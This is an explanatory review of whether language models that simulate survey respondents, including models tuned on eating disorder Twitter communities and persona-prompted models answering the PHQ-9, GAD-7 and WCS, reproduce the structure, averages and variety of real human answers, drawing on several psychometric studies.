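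A group's norms are probably still related to prevalence to some degree. People with an eating disorder may seek out a forum that celebrates fasting, and the forum may make some members worse. On the second point, Chu and colleagues cite a review that links participation in these communities to a higher risk of illness. How closely norms and prevalence are related has to be measured, and recovery forums are an exception because ill people gather there to discourage the same behavior.

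### Does the expected ranking count as evidence?

Chu and colleagues did not have members' answers to compare with the model's. Their main support for the screening results is that the ranking agrees with what they observed, since the community that glorifies thinness ranked as the riskiest and the one that criticizes diet culture as the safest.

To collect what psychologists call known-groups evidence for a depression questionnaire, for example, researchers might compare the scores of patients in treatment with those of people who have never been depressed. A clear difference supports the questionnaire because clinicians diagnosed the patients without using it.

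The eating disorder study lacks that independence, because each community's name and model both came from the same cluster's posts. If members exaggerate their fasting to impress each other, the exaggeration affects both the name and the model's answers, so the two would agree and both be wrong about the members.

But the agreement is only partly circular, because the models could have lost the difference between the communities during training, or the difference might not have affected their multiple-choice answers. If the average scores were randomly ordered, with two communities tied for last as in the study, the pro-eating-disorder community would come first and the anti-eating-disorder community would tie for last about one time in 15. The result is therefore some evidence that the answers reflect the posts, but not that they reflect the members' health.

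Hullman and colleagues, whose review mostly concerns persona-prompted models, say one common defense of a simulation is experts' judgment that its results look right. Such judgments are less convincing when the experts already know the results. Chu and colleagues had some reason to expect the keto community's high score, since they cite research linking restrictive diets to a higher risk. But GPT-4's summary of the healthy lifestyle community also mentions keto and fasting, and Chu and colleagues attribute that community's low score to healthy behaviors. Because an explanation was available for either result, neither could have counted against the method.

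A fairer test would have people write down their predictions before seeing any scores. It would also use groups that researchers can tell apart without reading the posts, such as a forum that admits only patients of an eating disorder clinic and a forum for the general public. This test would still not show how common a disorder is in an unfamiliar community, but agreement between the predictions and the scores would no longer come from basing both on the same posts.

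The published counts suggest that counting keywords without a model would not have produced the same ranking. Chu and colleagues counted the training tweets that mentioned each of their 27 test topics. The counts add up to 33 mentions for both the pro-eating-disorder and anti-eating-disorder communities, but the first total comes from 10,000 tweets and the second from 2,900, so the rates are 3.3 and 11.4 mentions per 1,000 tweets. The rates for the other communities are 1.2 for body image, 0.6 for weight-loss drugs, 0.3 for keto and 0 for healthy lifestyle.

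A keyword ranking would therefore put the anti-eating-disorder community first and the keto community second to last. Restoring the hashtags might change the order, but praise for thinspo and complaints about it would still count the same. GPT-4's one-sentence summaries capture the difference, describing one community as promoting disordered eating and the other as calling for an end to eating disorder Twitter. The trained models did better than a keyword count, but the summaries had already separated the two communities that the researchers expected at the top and bottom.

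### If the goal is only to rank talk

Much of this criticism is weaker if the researchers only want to rank communities by how their members talk. A platform's moderators may have hundreds of clusters and no time to read them all. They care about the posts because other people will see them, regardless of the writers' health. Silent members don't matter for this purpose, and the names and scores can come from the same text because both are supposed to describe it. A model that summarizes the posts may be all the moderators need.

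Hullman and colleagues describe a similar use in research, where simulations only help researchers decide what to study next with real people. An error then does less harm, provided that someone checks the results. Chu and colleagues recommend that human moderators review the model's decisions.

This more modest claim is also easier to test. Suppose experts read new posts from 100 communities without knowing the scores, and judge that 10 of the communities promote eating disorders. If moderators have time to review only 20 communities, a random choice would include two of the 10 on average. A method whose 20 highest-scoring communities included eight of the 10 would be useful, even if its scores had no clinical meaning. But it would have to beat simpler methods, such as asking a language model to read a sample of posts and rate the community directly.

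### What the questionnaire adds

Researchers could apply the questions in SWED to the posts themselves. A language model or a trained reader would go through a sample and record whether each post expresses fear of gaining weight, describes fasting, or treats weight as one of the most important things in life. They might find that 12% of posts express fear of weight gain, 3% reject it and 85% don't mention it. Anyone who doubted the figures could check them against the posts.

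A community-aligned model lacks the transparency of a direct reading of the community's posts. It also has to choose an option even when the community never discusses the subject, whereas a reader can record that there is no evidence. For instance, a reader of the pro-eating-disorder tweets might find nothing about purging, but the model still answered questions about vomiting and laxatives.

The best argument for the questionnaire is that a model might pick up what no single post states. Hundreds of remarks about mirrors, clothes and skipped meals could together indicate a strong fear of gaining weight, even if nobody mentions that fear, and a reader who judges posts one at a time would miss it. But the model might instead be repeating what Llama-3 had already learned about people who write such remarks. On subjects that the posts don't cover, only members' own answers could show which explanation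 is right.

A standard questionnaire also gives every community the same questions, which eating disorder specialists chose for good reasons. A direct reading can use those questions too, but it doesn't produce a familiar score from 0 to 100. The lack of a score may be an advantage, because a reader who sees 45.0 next to a clinical cut-off of 47 will naturally compare them.

For ranking communities, researchers could find out whether the questionnaire adds anything by using both methods to predict experts' ratings of new posts:

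expert rating = a + b × direct text measure + c × questionnaire score + error

If c were clearly above zero, the questionnaire would contain useful information that the direct measure missed. If c were close to zero, there would be little reason to train a model for each community. Six communities are too few to tell, because estimating a, b and c would leave only three degrees of freedom. A convincing test would need dozens of communities. The original Twitter network contained 402 clusters, although many may have too few tweets to train a model.

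## Whether simulated answers have the structure of human answers

Averaging five answers into a Weight Concerns Scale (WCS) score assumes that the five questions measure roughly the same thing. Comparing the pro-eating-disorder model's 45.0 with the Australian schoolgirls' average of 39.7 also assumes that the questions measure it in the same way in a model as in girls. Psychologists test both assumptions by examining how answers vary together, for example whether people who fear gaining weight also tend to feel fat. Chu and colleagues tested neither assumption, and one set of answers per community is too little data to test them. Most of the evidence on whether simulated answers vary together as human answers do comes from persona-prompted models, which can simulate hundreds of different respondents.

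### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many answers by a few unobserved traits, called factors. With a single factor, each answer has three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + residual

The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero, which researchers usually set at the group's average. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The residual covers everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the question.

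If the residuals are unrelated, two answers correlate only because both depend on the trait. When all the variables have a variance of 1, the predicted correlation is the product of the two loadings. For three questions with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the predicted correlations are therefore 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. If answers to the last two questions correlated at 0.75 instead of 0.42, one factor would not be enough to explain the correlation, and the researchers might look for a second factor shared by those two questions.

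In exploratory factor analysis, researchers let the data suggest how many factors there are and which questions belong to each. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the structure in advance and measure how well it reproduces the data. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), compares the proposed structure with one in which no questions are related. By a common rule, 0.90 is acceptable and 0.95 is good. Another, the RMSEA, measures misfit, so lower is better, with 0.08 acceptable and 0.06 good:

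RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) ÷ (df × (N − 1))]

Here χ² is the total misfit, df is the number of independent ways the structure could have failed, and N is the number of respondents. A good fit shows that the answers correlate as the theory predicts, but not what the factor is.

### Four levels of measurement invariance

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a formal definition of measurement invariance and applies it to language models:

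P(answers | trait level, group) = P(answers | trait level)

If a questionnaire measures a trait the same way in two groups, then once we know someone's trait level, also knowing their group does not help us predict their answers. If this does not hold between people and models, either the questionnaire is flawed or the trait works differently in models, assuming they have it at all.

Researchers usually test invariance in steps. They fit the same factor structure to both groups, then force more and more of its numbers to be equal and watch how much the fit worsens. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, describe four levels:

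| Level | What must match between the groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor | The general pattern, but no numbers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How much the trait varies in each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Residual | Also the variance of the residuals | Observed questionnaire scores |

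They accept a level only if, compared with the previous level, the CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

Suppose that people with an average level of weight concern score 35 on the question about the importance of weight, and simulated respondents with the same level score 65. The intercepts differ, so scalar invariance fails. The simulated respondents would get higher WCS scores without being any more concerned.

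WCS scores and the cut-off of 47 are both observed scores, so by the standard in the table, comparing a model with either the cut-off or the schoolgirls requires the strictest level. Residuals matter for a cut-off because random variation moves respondents away from the average. If one group's answers are noisier, the share scoring 47 or more will differ between the groups, even when both are equally concerned about weight.

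### Differential item functioning

Invariance tests usually cover a whole questionnaire at once, so researchers use tests for differential item functioning to find the individual questions that bias comparisons between groups. They match respondents from two groups on their overall level of the trait, then check whether the groups still answer a question differently. For example, if women report more crying than equally depressed men, a question about crying will make women look more depressed than they are.

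Psychologists run these tests even when every respondent is human. *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) and Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Shevlin, Butter and McBride, 2022) looks for item differences by age, sex and country in survey data from 6,054 people in the UK, Ireland, Spain and Italy. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often they had each of nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The GAD-7 uses the same format for seven symptoms of anxiety.

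Simulated men and women can also differ from each other in ways that real men and women do not. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answer the CES-D, another depression questionnaire, as people of different backgrounds. Some questions worked differently for male and female personas, but not in the same pattern as in human data. Someone using these personas to screen the questionnaire for gender bias could remove the wrong questions.

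The pro-eating-disorder model scored above the schoolgirls on the WCS only because of its answer about the importance of weight. In a human group, that would be a good reason to test the importance question. With one answer per question, we can't tell whether the question works differently in the model or whether the community really places unusual importance on weight.

### When high consistency is a warning

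The most common measure of internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha, is much easier to calculate than any of these tests. For K questions with equal variances and an average correlation of r:

alpha = K × r ÷ [1 + (K − 1) × r]

Nine questions with an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of 0.86. If the average correlation is 0.8, alpha rises to 0.97, regardless of why the answers correlate.

Suppose a researcher tells half of the simulated respondents that they are mildly depressed and the other half that they are moderately depressed. If the first half answer 1 to all nine PHQ-9 questions and the second half answer 2, Cronbach's alpha is exactly 1, the highest possible value. Real people with depression have different mixes of symptoms, so one person may sleep badly but eat normally while another does the reverse. An alpha well above the human value can therefore be a sign that the simulated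 respondents are too uniform.

Alpha can also be normal when the expected structure doesn't fit the answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality test to three models. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. The fit of the expected five-factor structure was far below the acceptable level, even where alpha looked normal. Meyer and colleagues later found the same weakness in many more models.

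### Four studies with simulated samples

Researchers doubted early on that prompted models could reproduce the structure of human answers. Cipriani and colleagues cite *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) when they write that there is little evidence that simulated data can represent traits in individuals. They had the more modest aim of finding out whether simulated answers could help researchers try out a new questionnaire before paying real people to complete it.

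They ran four preregistered studies, meaning they published their hypotheses and methods in advance. Each compared about 300 people from the United Kingdom with about 300 simulated respondents. To simulate each respondent, they told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to impersonate someone of a particular age and gender, and in three studies a particular ethnicity. The model then answered the whole questionnaire at once.

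The first two studies tested whether simulated answers had the known structure of an existing questionnaire. In the other two, the researchers wrote new questions, used simulated answers to choose among them and find a structure, and only then collected answers from people to see whether the structure held.

| Study | Subject of the questionnaire | CFI of the expected structure | Highest invariance level reported |
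|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Awareness of climate change in daily life (15 questions) | 0.827, in simulated answers | None |
| 2 | Confidence with digital technology (25 questions) | 0.945, in simulated answers | Metric, in part |
| 3 | Shame and guilt about using AI (9 questions) | 0.963, in people's answers | Scalar |
| 4 | Anxiety about AI (13 questions) | 0.943, in people's answers | Scalar |

Cipriani and colleagues conclude that the simulation recovered the structure in three of the four studies. This is a success, particularly for the new questionnaires, whose results the model could not have memorized. But some of the successes were narrow. The RMSEA was 0.091 in Study 2 and 0.088 in Study 4, both above the acceptable limit of 0.08. In Study 3, the CFI fell by 0.011 at the scalar level, just over the researchers' limit of 0.010, and they called the result approximate invariance.

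None of the studies reached residual invariance, and all missed it by a wide margin. In Study 4, for example, the CFI dropped from 0.949 to 0.390. By the researchers' account of the four levels, this means simulated and real questionnaire scores can't be compared directly, even for the two questionnaires with the best results.

The researchers suggest that the new questionnaires reached a higher level because models interpret questions in a more standardized way than people do. Selection may also have helped, because the researchers kept the questions that the model's answers grouped neatly, and such questions are often close in meaning. A model can give similar answers to similar sentences without representing anything about shame or anxiety, and people tend to answer them alike too.

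Averaging may also have made the structure look cleaner. The researchers asked for each simulated respondent's answers with three differently worded prompts, then averaged the three answers to each question. This removes some of the random variation, which strengthens the correlations between questions. It also changes the variance of the scores, which may explain part of the mismatch in variance.

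The variance and the shape of the distribution differed significantly between simulated and real respondents on every subscale in all four studies. Typical scores were similar on all four subscales in Study 1, where the simulated answers did not reproduce the human structure, but differed on four of the five subscales in Study 4, where they did. A model can therefore reproduce the structure of human answers without matching their typical scores, or the reverse, so evidence for one cannot replace evidence for the other.

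Each of the 331 simulated respondents in Study 2 had the same age and gender as a particular real respondent, so individuals could also be compared. The scores of these pairs correlated at only 0.19 to 0.35. Each of the six simulated subscale scores correlated at least as strongly with the real problem-solving score as with any other real score. For example, the simulated score for using technology safely correlated at 0.20 with the real score for using it safely, but at 0.29 with the real score for solving problems. The model had apparently learned that age and gender are related to general confidence with technology, but not which skills a particular person was confident in.

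Cipriani and colleagues describe a deeper objection to their method, suggested by a colleague. Statistical tests treat the 300 simulated respondents as 300 individuals, but all the answers come from one model with fixed parameters. Some of the variation comes from the age, gender and ethnicity in the prompt. The rest is randomness in how the model picks words, and they call it a category error to treat that randomness as differences between people.

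### A statistical baseline without a language model

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026 against the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees. The employees answered 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement with work and job performance in March and April 2020. The researchers wrote profiles of 100 of these employees, with facts such as age, education, job level and length of service, and each model answered the questionnaire as each person. Using Lithuanian made it harder for models to succeed by repeating what they had read in English.

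The researchers combined five comparisons into one similarity score, on which 1 is a perfect match:

similarity = 0.25 × distribution of answers + 0.25 × correlations + 0.20 × reliability + 0.20 × indirect effect + 0.10 × group differences

For reliability, they measured how far a model's alpha was from the human value, so a model lost points if its answers were more or less consistent than the human answers.

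The best model scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89 rather than 1, because a sample of 100 differs by chance from the full group of 263. The researchers also fitted a Gaussian copula to the answers of only the other 163 employees. This statistical method estimates how often people choose each answer and how the answers correlate, then generates random respondents with the same frequencies and correlations. It scored 0.82 without using a language model.

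This comparison is a little unfair to the language models. The copula needs real answers from similar people, and the models had none. For a community that nobody has surveyed, a researcher can't build a copula, so a score of 0.81 without any data might seem impressive. But the other results show how much an overall score can hide:

- A simple classifier could almost perfectly separate simulated from real respondents. Its median AUC was 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
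- Simulated respondents used less of the answer scale. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for real people.
- When the researchers trained a statistical model on simulated answers and used it to predict real people's scores, its average R² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The same method trained on real people reached 0.28.

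The models' simulated answers also contained relationships that were absent from the human data. An indirect effect works through an intermediate step. Among the employees, a positive attitude to change was associated with more engagement at work (a coefficient of 0.42), and engagement was associated with better performance (0.39), which gives an indirect effect of 0.42 × 0.39, or about 0.16. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also examined seven other paths that had no significant indirect effect in the human data, and the simulated answers showed significant effects on four of them. A model may generate what sounds psychologically reasonable, whether or not it is true of the group. Likewise, if simulated answers for an eating disorder community showed body dissatisfaction leading to fasting through fear of weight gain, the result might reflect a familiar theory rather than the community's members.

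The simulated answers reproduced some relationships well. When the researchers changed only the job level in a profile, from managerial to non-managerial or the reverse, the answers shifted by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. Changing the gender shifted them by only 0.06 standard deviations.

The similarity score leaves out factor structure, which the researchers examined separately with Tucker's φ, a measure of how alike two sets of loadings are:

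φ = sum of (x × y) ÷ √[sum of x² × sum of y²]

Here x and y are a question's loadings in the two groups. When all the loadings are high, φ can be near 1 even if the two groups' loadings agree poorly. For example, if three questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model, the order is reversed but φ is 0.97. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the questions many times to see what values would arise by chance. On the work engagement questionnaire, 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. They also tried a test of invariance, but dropped it because the factor models often failed to reach a solution with so few respondents.

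The models nevertheless gave consistent answers. When the researchers had 31 of them answer again 20 times for the same 30 profiles, the median reliability was 0.87, and 23 models matched or exceeded a published human value of 0.78. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a benchmark that compares simulated and human answers, treats such repeated runs as evidence only of the model's repeatability. It lists invariance between the two as not established.

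### How good fit and failed invariance can both be true

Studies of clinical questionnaires seem to disagree about the structure of simulated answers. Villarreal-Zegarra and Bellido-Boza fitted factor models to simulated answers to the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts. According to *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026), they reported good fit and high internal consistency. *The reliability illusion in synthetic patients* (Shen and Han, 2026) also found high consistency on the PHQ-9, but scalar invariance failed and some questions were biased. According to *The Average Patient* (2026), this result shows that the questions in four open-weight models "do not function as in survey respondents".

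These results are compatible because fit and alpha depend on how answers vary together, not how high they are. Suppose a researcher adds 1 to every simulated PHQ-9 answer about sleep and subtracts 1 from every answer about low mood, ignoring the ends of the scale. The correlations stay the same, so the fit and alpha do too. The total scores also stay the same. But a simulated respondent now reports more trouble sleeping and less sadness than a real person with the same level of depression. The intercepts of these two questions no longer match, so scalar invariance fails.

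Good fit can also come from the prompt. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 people with mild depression, who average 1 on each of eight questions, and 100 with moderate depression, who average 2. Within each group, the answers vary randomly around the average with a variance of 0.25, and the answer to one question has no relation to the answer to another. The researcher then combines the groups. The difference between their averages adds another 0.25 to the variance of each question, and this part is common to all eight, so:

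correlation between any two questions = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5

A single factor fits these data perfectly, and alpha is 0.89, but the factor reflects only whether the prompt said "mild" or "moderate". Among respondents who received the same prompt, answers to different questions are uncorrelated.

To rule this out, researchers need to fit the factor model separately within each group of simulated respondents given the same description. Keough did so with simulated answers from four language models for 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Whether the structure held depended on the language model, and the relationships among symptoms changed from one demographic group to another. Subtracting a constant could correct scores that were too high if every group had the same structure, but it can't correct differences in how symptoms relate to each other.

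Keough's procedure also shows how answers to a familiar questionnaire can have a plausible structure even though no one was measured. The prompts gave the models the questionnaire's name, the number of questions and the answer scale, but not the questions. When asked separately to list the PHQ-8 questions, every model listed them in the standard order on all 40 attempts. Their answers therefore drew on what they had already learned about the questionnaire, which may include the usual relationships among its questions.

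Some structure survives when researchers remove the effect of overall severity. *The Average Patient* compares the remaining correlations among PHQ-9 symptoms in 17 prompted models with those in a survey of 41,714 American adults. The similarity was between 0.13 and 0.61 for the models, and between 0.53 and 0.77 for smaller samples of real people with the same total scores. Sixteen of the 17 models did worse than the real samples. Adding enough noise to make the simulated respondents as varied as real ones reduced the similarity to between 0.01 and 0.12. Raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, could therefore make the spread of answers more realistic without improving the correlations among symptoms.

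### One set of answers per community

All these tests need many respondents who differ from one another. In the studies of persona-prompted models, most of the variation that could represent real differences came from the facts in the prompts. A community-aligned model has no profiles to vary, so the successes of persona-prompted models do not directly apply to it.

Having the model answer the whole questionnaire in each run would at least produce correlations between questions, but these would describe the model's output, not how attitudes combine in individual members of the community. The model was tuned on tweets without user names, so it had little chance to learn which attitudes the same person holds. If untuned Llama-3's answers had the same factor structure, that structure would not be evidence about the community.

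Keough counts each combination of model and demographic description as one case, however many times the model answers. Counting all 28,800 answers as separate people would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small. This method also suits community-aligned models, so Chu and colleagues' six models should count as six cases rather than 300.

We calculated Cronbach's alpha for those six cases from the WCS answers that Chu and colleagues published, scoring the five questions from 0 to 100. Alpha is about 0.60, but it drops to slightly below zero (−0.08) without the pro-eating-disorder model. Among the other five models, one with a high answer to one question was no more likely to have high answers to the rest. Six cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the published answers don't support treating the WCS as a single scale across these communities.

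For a proper test, researchers could train models on a larger set of communities, perhaps 200, and analyze the structure of the models' answers. To test invariance, they would also need average answers from real members of many communities, because the structure across groups can differ from the structure across individuals, as in Robinson's census figures.

Even then, differences between models could dominate the results. In Plisiecki and colleagues' study of 50 models and 45 questionnaires, one dimension accounted for almost half of the variation, and 32 of the questionnaires correlated with it at more than 0.5, positively or negatively. Questionnaires about empathy, mindfulness and difficulty controlling emotions all correlated with it at 0.93 or more, although psychologists designed them to measure different things. Those models answered without a persona and differed in their developers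 and training. Community-aligned models that share a base model should differ less, but training on tweets could still make some more likely than others to claim human feelings, which would raise or lower many answers together and look like a psychological trait.

Another approach is to simulate each member of the group individually. *Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) removed identifying details from the posting histories of Italian Reddit users who reported depression or anxiety, and turned each history into a persona. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then completed the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 several times as each persona.

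This design prompts the model instead of fine-tuning it, but it keeps each user's posts together, so it can in principle represent which attitudes occur in the same person. It would also give a researcher enough different respondents for a factor analysis. It still leaves out members who never post. The users whom Chu and colleagues kept also averaged only about eight tweets each, which is probably too few to build a persona. To test invariance, researchers would need the same users, or comparable ones, to answer the questionnaire themselves.

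## How simulated patients differ from real ones on clinical questionnaires

Simulated answers can describe people who are too ill on average, or too much alike, even when the answers correlate with one another much as human answers do. Several research teams have measured both problems by having language models answer clinical questionnaires as patients or as members of a demographic group. Nearly all of these models were prompted with a persona, and none was trained on a community's posts.

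Most of the results come from the PHQ-9 and the eight-question PHQ-8, which measure depression, and the GAD-7, which measures anxiety. The PHQ-9 has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3, so totals range from 0 to 27. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. The usual threshold for a positive screen is 10 on both the PHQ-9 and the PHQ-8. GAD-7 totals go up to 21.

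The EDE-Q (Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire) covers the past 28 days. It has 22 questions about eating, weight and shape, answered on a scale from 0 to 6, and six that ask for counts of behaviors. The 22 answers give four subscale scores (restraint, eating concern, shape concern and weight concern), and the global score is their average.

### Too many symptoms on average

Keough had four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, fill out 28,800 PHQ-8 forms for 120 demographic groups. Half the prompts described the person in the style of a clinician's notes, and the other half were written in the first person. Each model answered every prompt 30 times. Keough compared the answers with those from NHANES, a US government health survey that asked a representative sample of adults the same questions between 2005 and 2018.

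Every group with a benchmark came out too depressed, by 2.8 to 5.5 points:

| Group | Survey average | Simulated average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 | 4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 | 3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
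| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

Excluding the transgender personas, for whom the survey has no benchmark, 18.2% of simulated forms reached the threshold of 10, compared with 7.5% of American adults. That share was 9.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 23.6% for Gemini-3-Flash, so the choice of model alone could more than double the estimated share of people who screen positive.

Part of the gap may come from the survey data used for comparison. Interviewers asked the survey questions aloud, and people admit more when they fill in a form privately. A later wave of the survey let people answer on a computer, and using that wave shrinks the smallest gap from 2.75 points to 1.83. The prompts also resembled a medical screening, and people who visit a doctor have more symptoms than the general public. Keough estimates that comparing the personas with primary care patients would leave about half of the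 overall gap. The low-income personas were on Medicaid, the public insurance program, and comparing them with low-income adults on Medicaid reduces their gap from 5.48 points to 4.21. None of these adjustments closes the gap on its own.

The shape of the distribution was also wrong. In the survey, 77.1% of adults scored 4 or below, and about one in 170 scored 20 or more. In the simulation, 55.3% of forms scored between 5 and 9, and none of the 14,400 forms for cisgender personas reached 20. The average was too high even though the most severe cases were missing. A test of a screening tool on these forms would include far too many mild cases and no severe ones.

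The simulation distorted the differences between groups, which subtracting four points from every score would not correct. The gap between people with low and high incomes grew from 2.02 points in the survey to 4.75 in the simulation, while two racial gaps disappeared. For example, Black adults scored 0.33 points above White adults in the survey but 0.13 below them in the simulation, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. These distortions are a more serious problem for ranking groups than an error that all groups share.

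The individual forms looked plausible when checked against the rule that a diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest. Of the forms with a total of 10 or more, 97.3% had at least one of these symptoms at a level of 2 or higher. If each form's answers had been redrawn at random from the same model's answers, with the total held fixed, about four times as many forms would have broken the rule.

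### Changes from one run to the next

When Keough ran the same prompt twice on the same model, the two completed questionnaires fell into different severity categories about a third of the time (35.4% for the clinical wording and 32.2% for the first-person wording). In about one pair in five, the scores fell on opposite sides of the threshold of 10.

These changes can result from small differences between the simulated people. Two runs differed by less than two points on average, but many totals lay close to a boundary, and a change from 9 to 10 is enough to turn mild depression into moderate. The variation is a problem if each run stands for the same patient, but not if each stands for a different person, because two real people with the same race, gender, income and relationship status could easily differ by more than two points.

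Making the model less random can hide the problem. Keough repeated part of the study at temperature 0, the least random setting. Category changes fell by 36 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but hardly at all for another model, GLM-4.7. In 15 of 48 combinations of model and demographic group, at least 20% of the original runs had scored 10 or more and at least 20% had scored below 10. At temperature 0, all the runs for each of these combinations fell on the same side of that threshold, so the results no longer showed any uncertainty.

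### Too little variety at the same total

Keough's study could not measure whether simulated people differ as much as real ones, because it repeated a single description of each demographic group. To measure this, *The Average Patient* compares people and models whose total scores match. Two people can both score 12 on the PHQ-9 with very different symptoms. One might answer 3 to the questions about sleep, fatigue, appetite and concentration, and 0 to the other five. Another might answer 2 to the questions about sleep, fatigue and appetite, and 1 to the other six. Added up across the nine questions, the differences between their answers come to 10 points.

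The researchers measured variety by averaging this difference over pairs of respondents with the same total score. Without this matching, a group with both mild and severe cases would look varied even if everyone at a given severity had identical symptoms.

In one study, 17 models each completed about 450 PHQ-9 forms after being given a one-line persona, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression". These forms were compared with people's answers in NHANES. At total scores between 15 and 24, two real people's forms differed by 7.4 points on average, whereas two forms from the same model differed by 0.8 to 2.4. Real people answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions, and the models to at most 4.5%. The models reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts on at least 99% of their forms, while only 47% to 60% of real people with the same totals did.

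The researchers repeated the comparison with other questionnaires on anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, physical complaints and post-traumatic stress. Real respondents were 1.5 to 11 times as varied as the models, depending on the model and the questionnaire. The models often left out some unusual symptoms. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, they reported fainting 21% of the time, compared with 76% for real people with the same total scores.

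### The information budget and the average patient

The variety in a set of simulated forms can come from differences between the prompts or from randomness when the model answers the same prompt again. The researchers express this as a limit, which they call the information budget. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is, in bits:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all possible answers)

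A certain answer has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely answers have 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. For a whole questionnaire:

entropy of the forms ≤ entropy of the personas + sum of the entropies of the single answers to a given persona

Personas cannot add more variety to the completed questionnaires than there is among the personas themselves. Individual answers add the most variety when they are all independent, because any connection between them makes a questionnaire easier to predict.

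A persona that specifies one of four severity levels adds at most 2 bits of variety to a model's answers. The rest has to come from randomness, and the models' answers were not very random. Answers to a PHQ-9 question had an average entropy of 0.29 to 0.73 bits for the models, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same total scores. Over all nine questions, the least predictable model's answers have at most about 6.6 bits of entropy, equivalent to 97 equally likely completed questionnaires. The limit is about 6 questionnaires for the most predictable model and between 1,300 and 12,500 for real people.

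The budget limits the variety but does not predict which answers a model will choose. For that, the researchers propose the average-patient hypothesis. It holds that for each question, a model nearly always picks the answer that is typical of the named condition and severity:

P(typical answer to a question) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a small probability of giving any other answer. Every PHQ-9 question covers a core symptom of depression, so the typical answer to each should be 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The predicted totals for the nine questions are therefore 9, 18 and 27. A total of 9 is at the top of the mild range, but 18 is four points above the top of the moderate range.

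If ε is 0.05, the chance that at least one of the nine answers is not typical is at most 9 × 0.05, or 45%, so at least 55% of the forms for a given severity would be identical. "Not at all" would make up at most 5% of the answers. Two answers to the same question would differ at most 10% of the time, and by no more than 3 points, so two forms would differ by at most 2.7 points on average. The models' results were close to all of these figures.

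The predicted totals were less accurate. The models' median totals were 12 for mild depression, 17 for moderate and 25 for severe, so the predictions were close for moderate and severe depression but too low for mild. The hypothesis is also a simplification. When the researchers gave ten of the models one question at a time and read the probabilities of the answers, the most likely answer matched the severity on only 63% to 85% of the questions. Real people with comparable totals gave the matching answer on 48% to 56%.

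GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 exceeded the mild range on 98% and 94% of forms even when the prompt described only a mild effect on daily life and named no severity. This suggests that the high totals for mild depression are not just the result of a model taking "mild depression" to mean a diagnosis, which normally goes with a total of 10 or more.

### People who pretend to be ill

To test whether anyone who imitates a patient falls back on a stereotype, the researchers used data from an earlier study in which university students completed a 20-question checklist of post-traumatic symptoms. Sixty-nine of the students had been physically or psychologically injured. Another 39 were uninjured, but the earlier study's instructions gave them a reason to pretend they were injured, which was a tuition reduction they did not qualify for. A further 46 uninjured students answered honestly.

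Students who pretended to be injured answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, and honest uninjured students did so 0.99 times as often. When the models played a genuinely injured student, their highest ratio was 0.37. When asked to pretend to be injured for the fee reduction, 15 of the 17 models raised both their total scores and their share of "extremely" answers, whereas the students who pretended scored no higher than the injured ones.

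Imitation alone therefore does not explain the models' uniform answers. The students may have had an advantage because they could draw on their own experience. Even uninjured students who answered honestly reported about nine of the 20 symptoms. This is also a single study of students and injuries, with small groups, so people who imitate depression or an eating disorder might do worse.

### Attempts to restore variety

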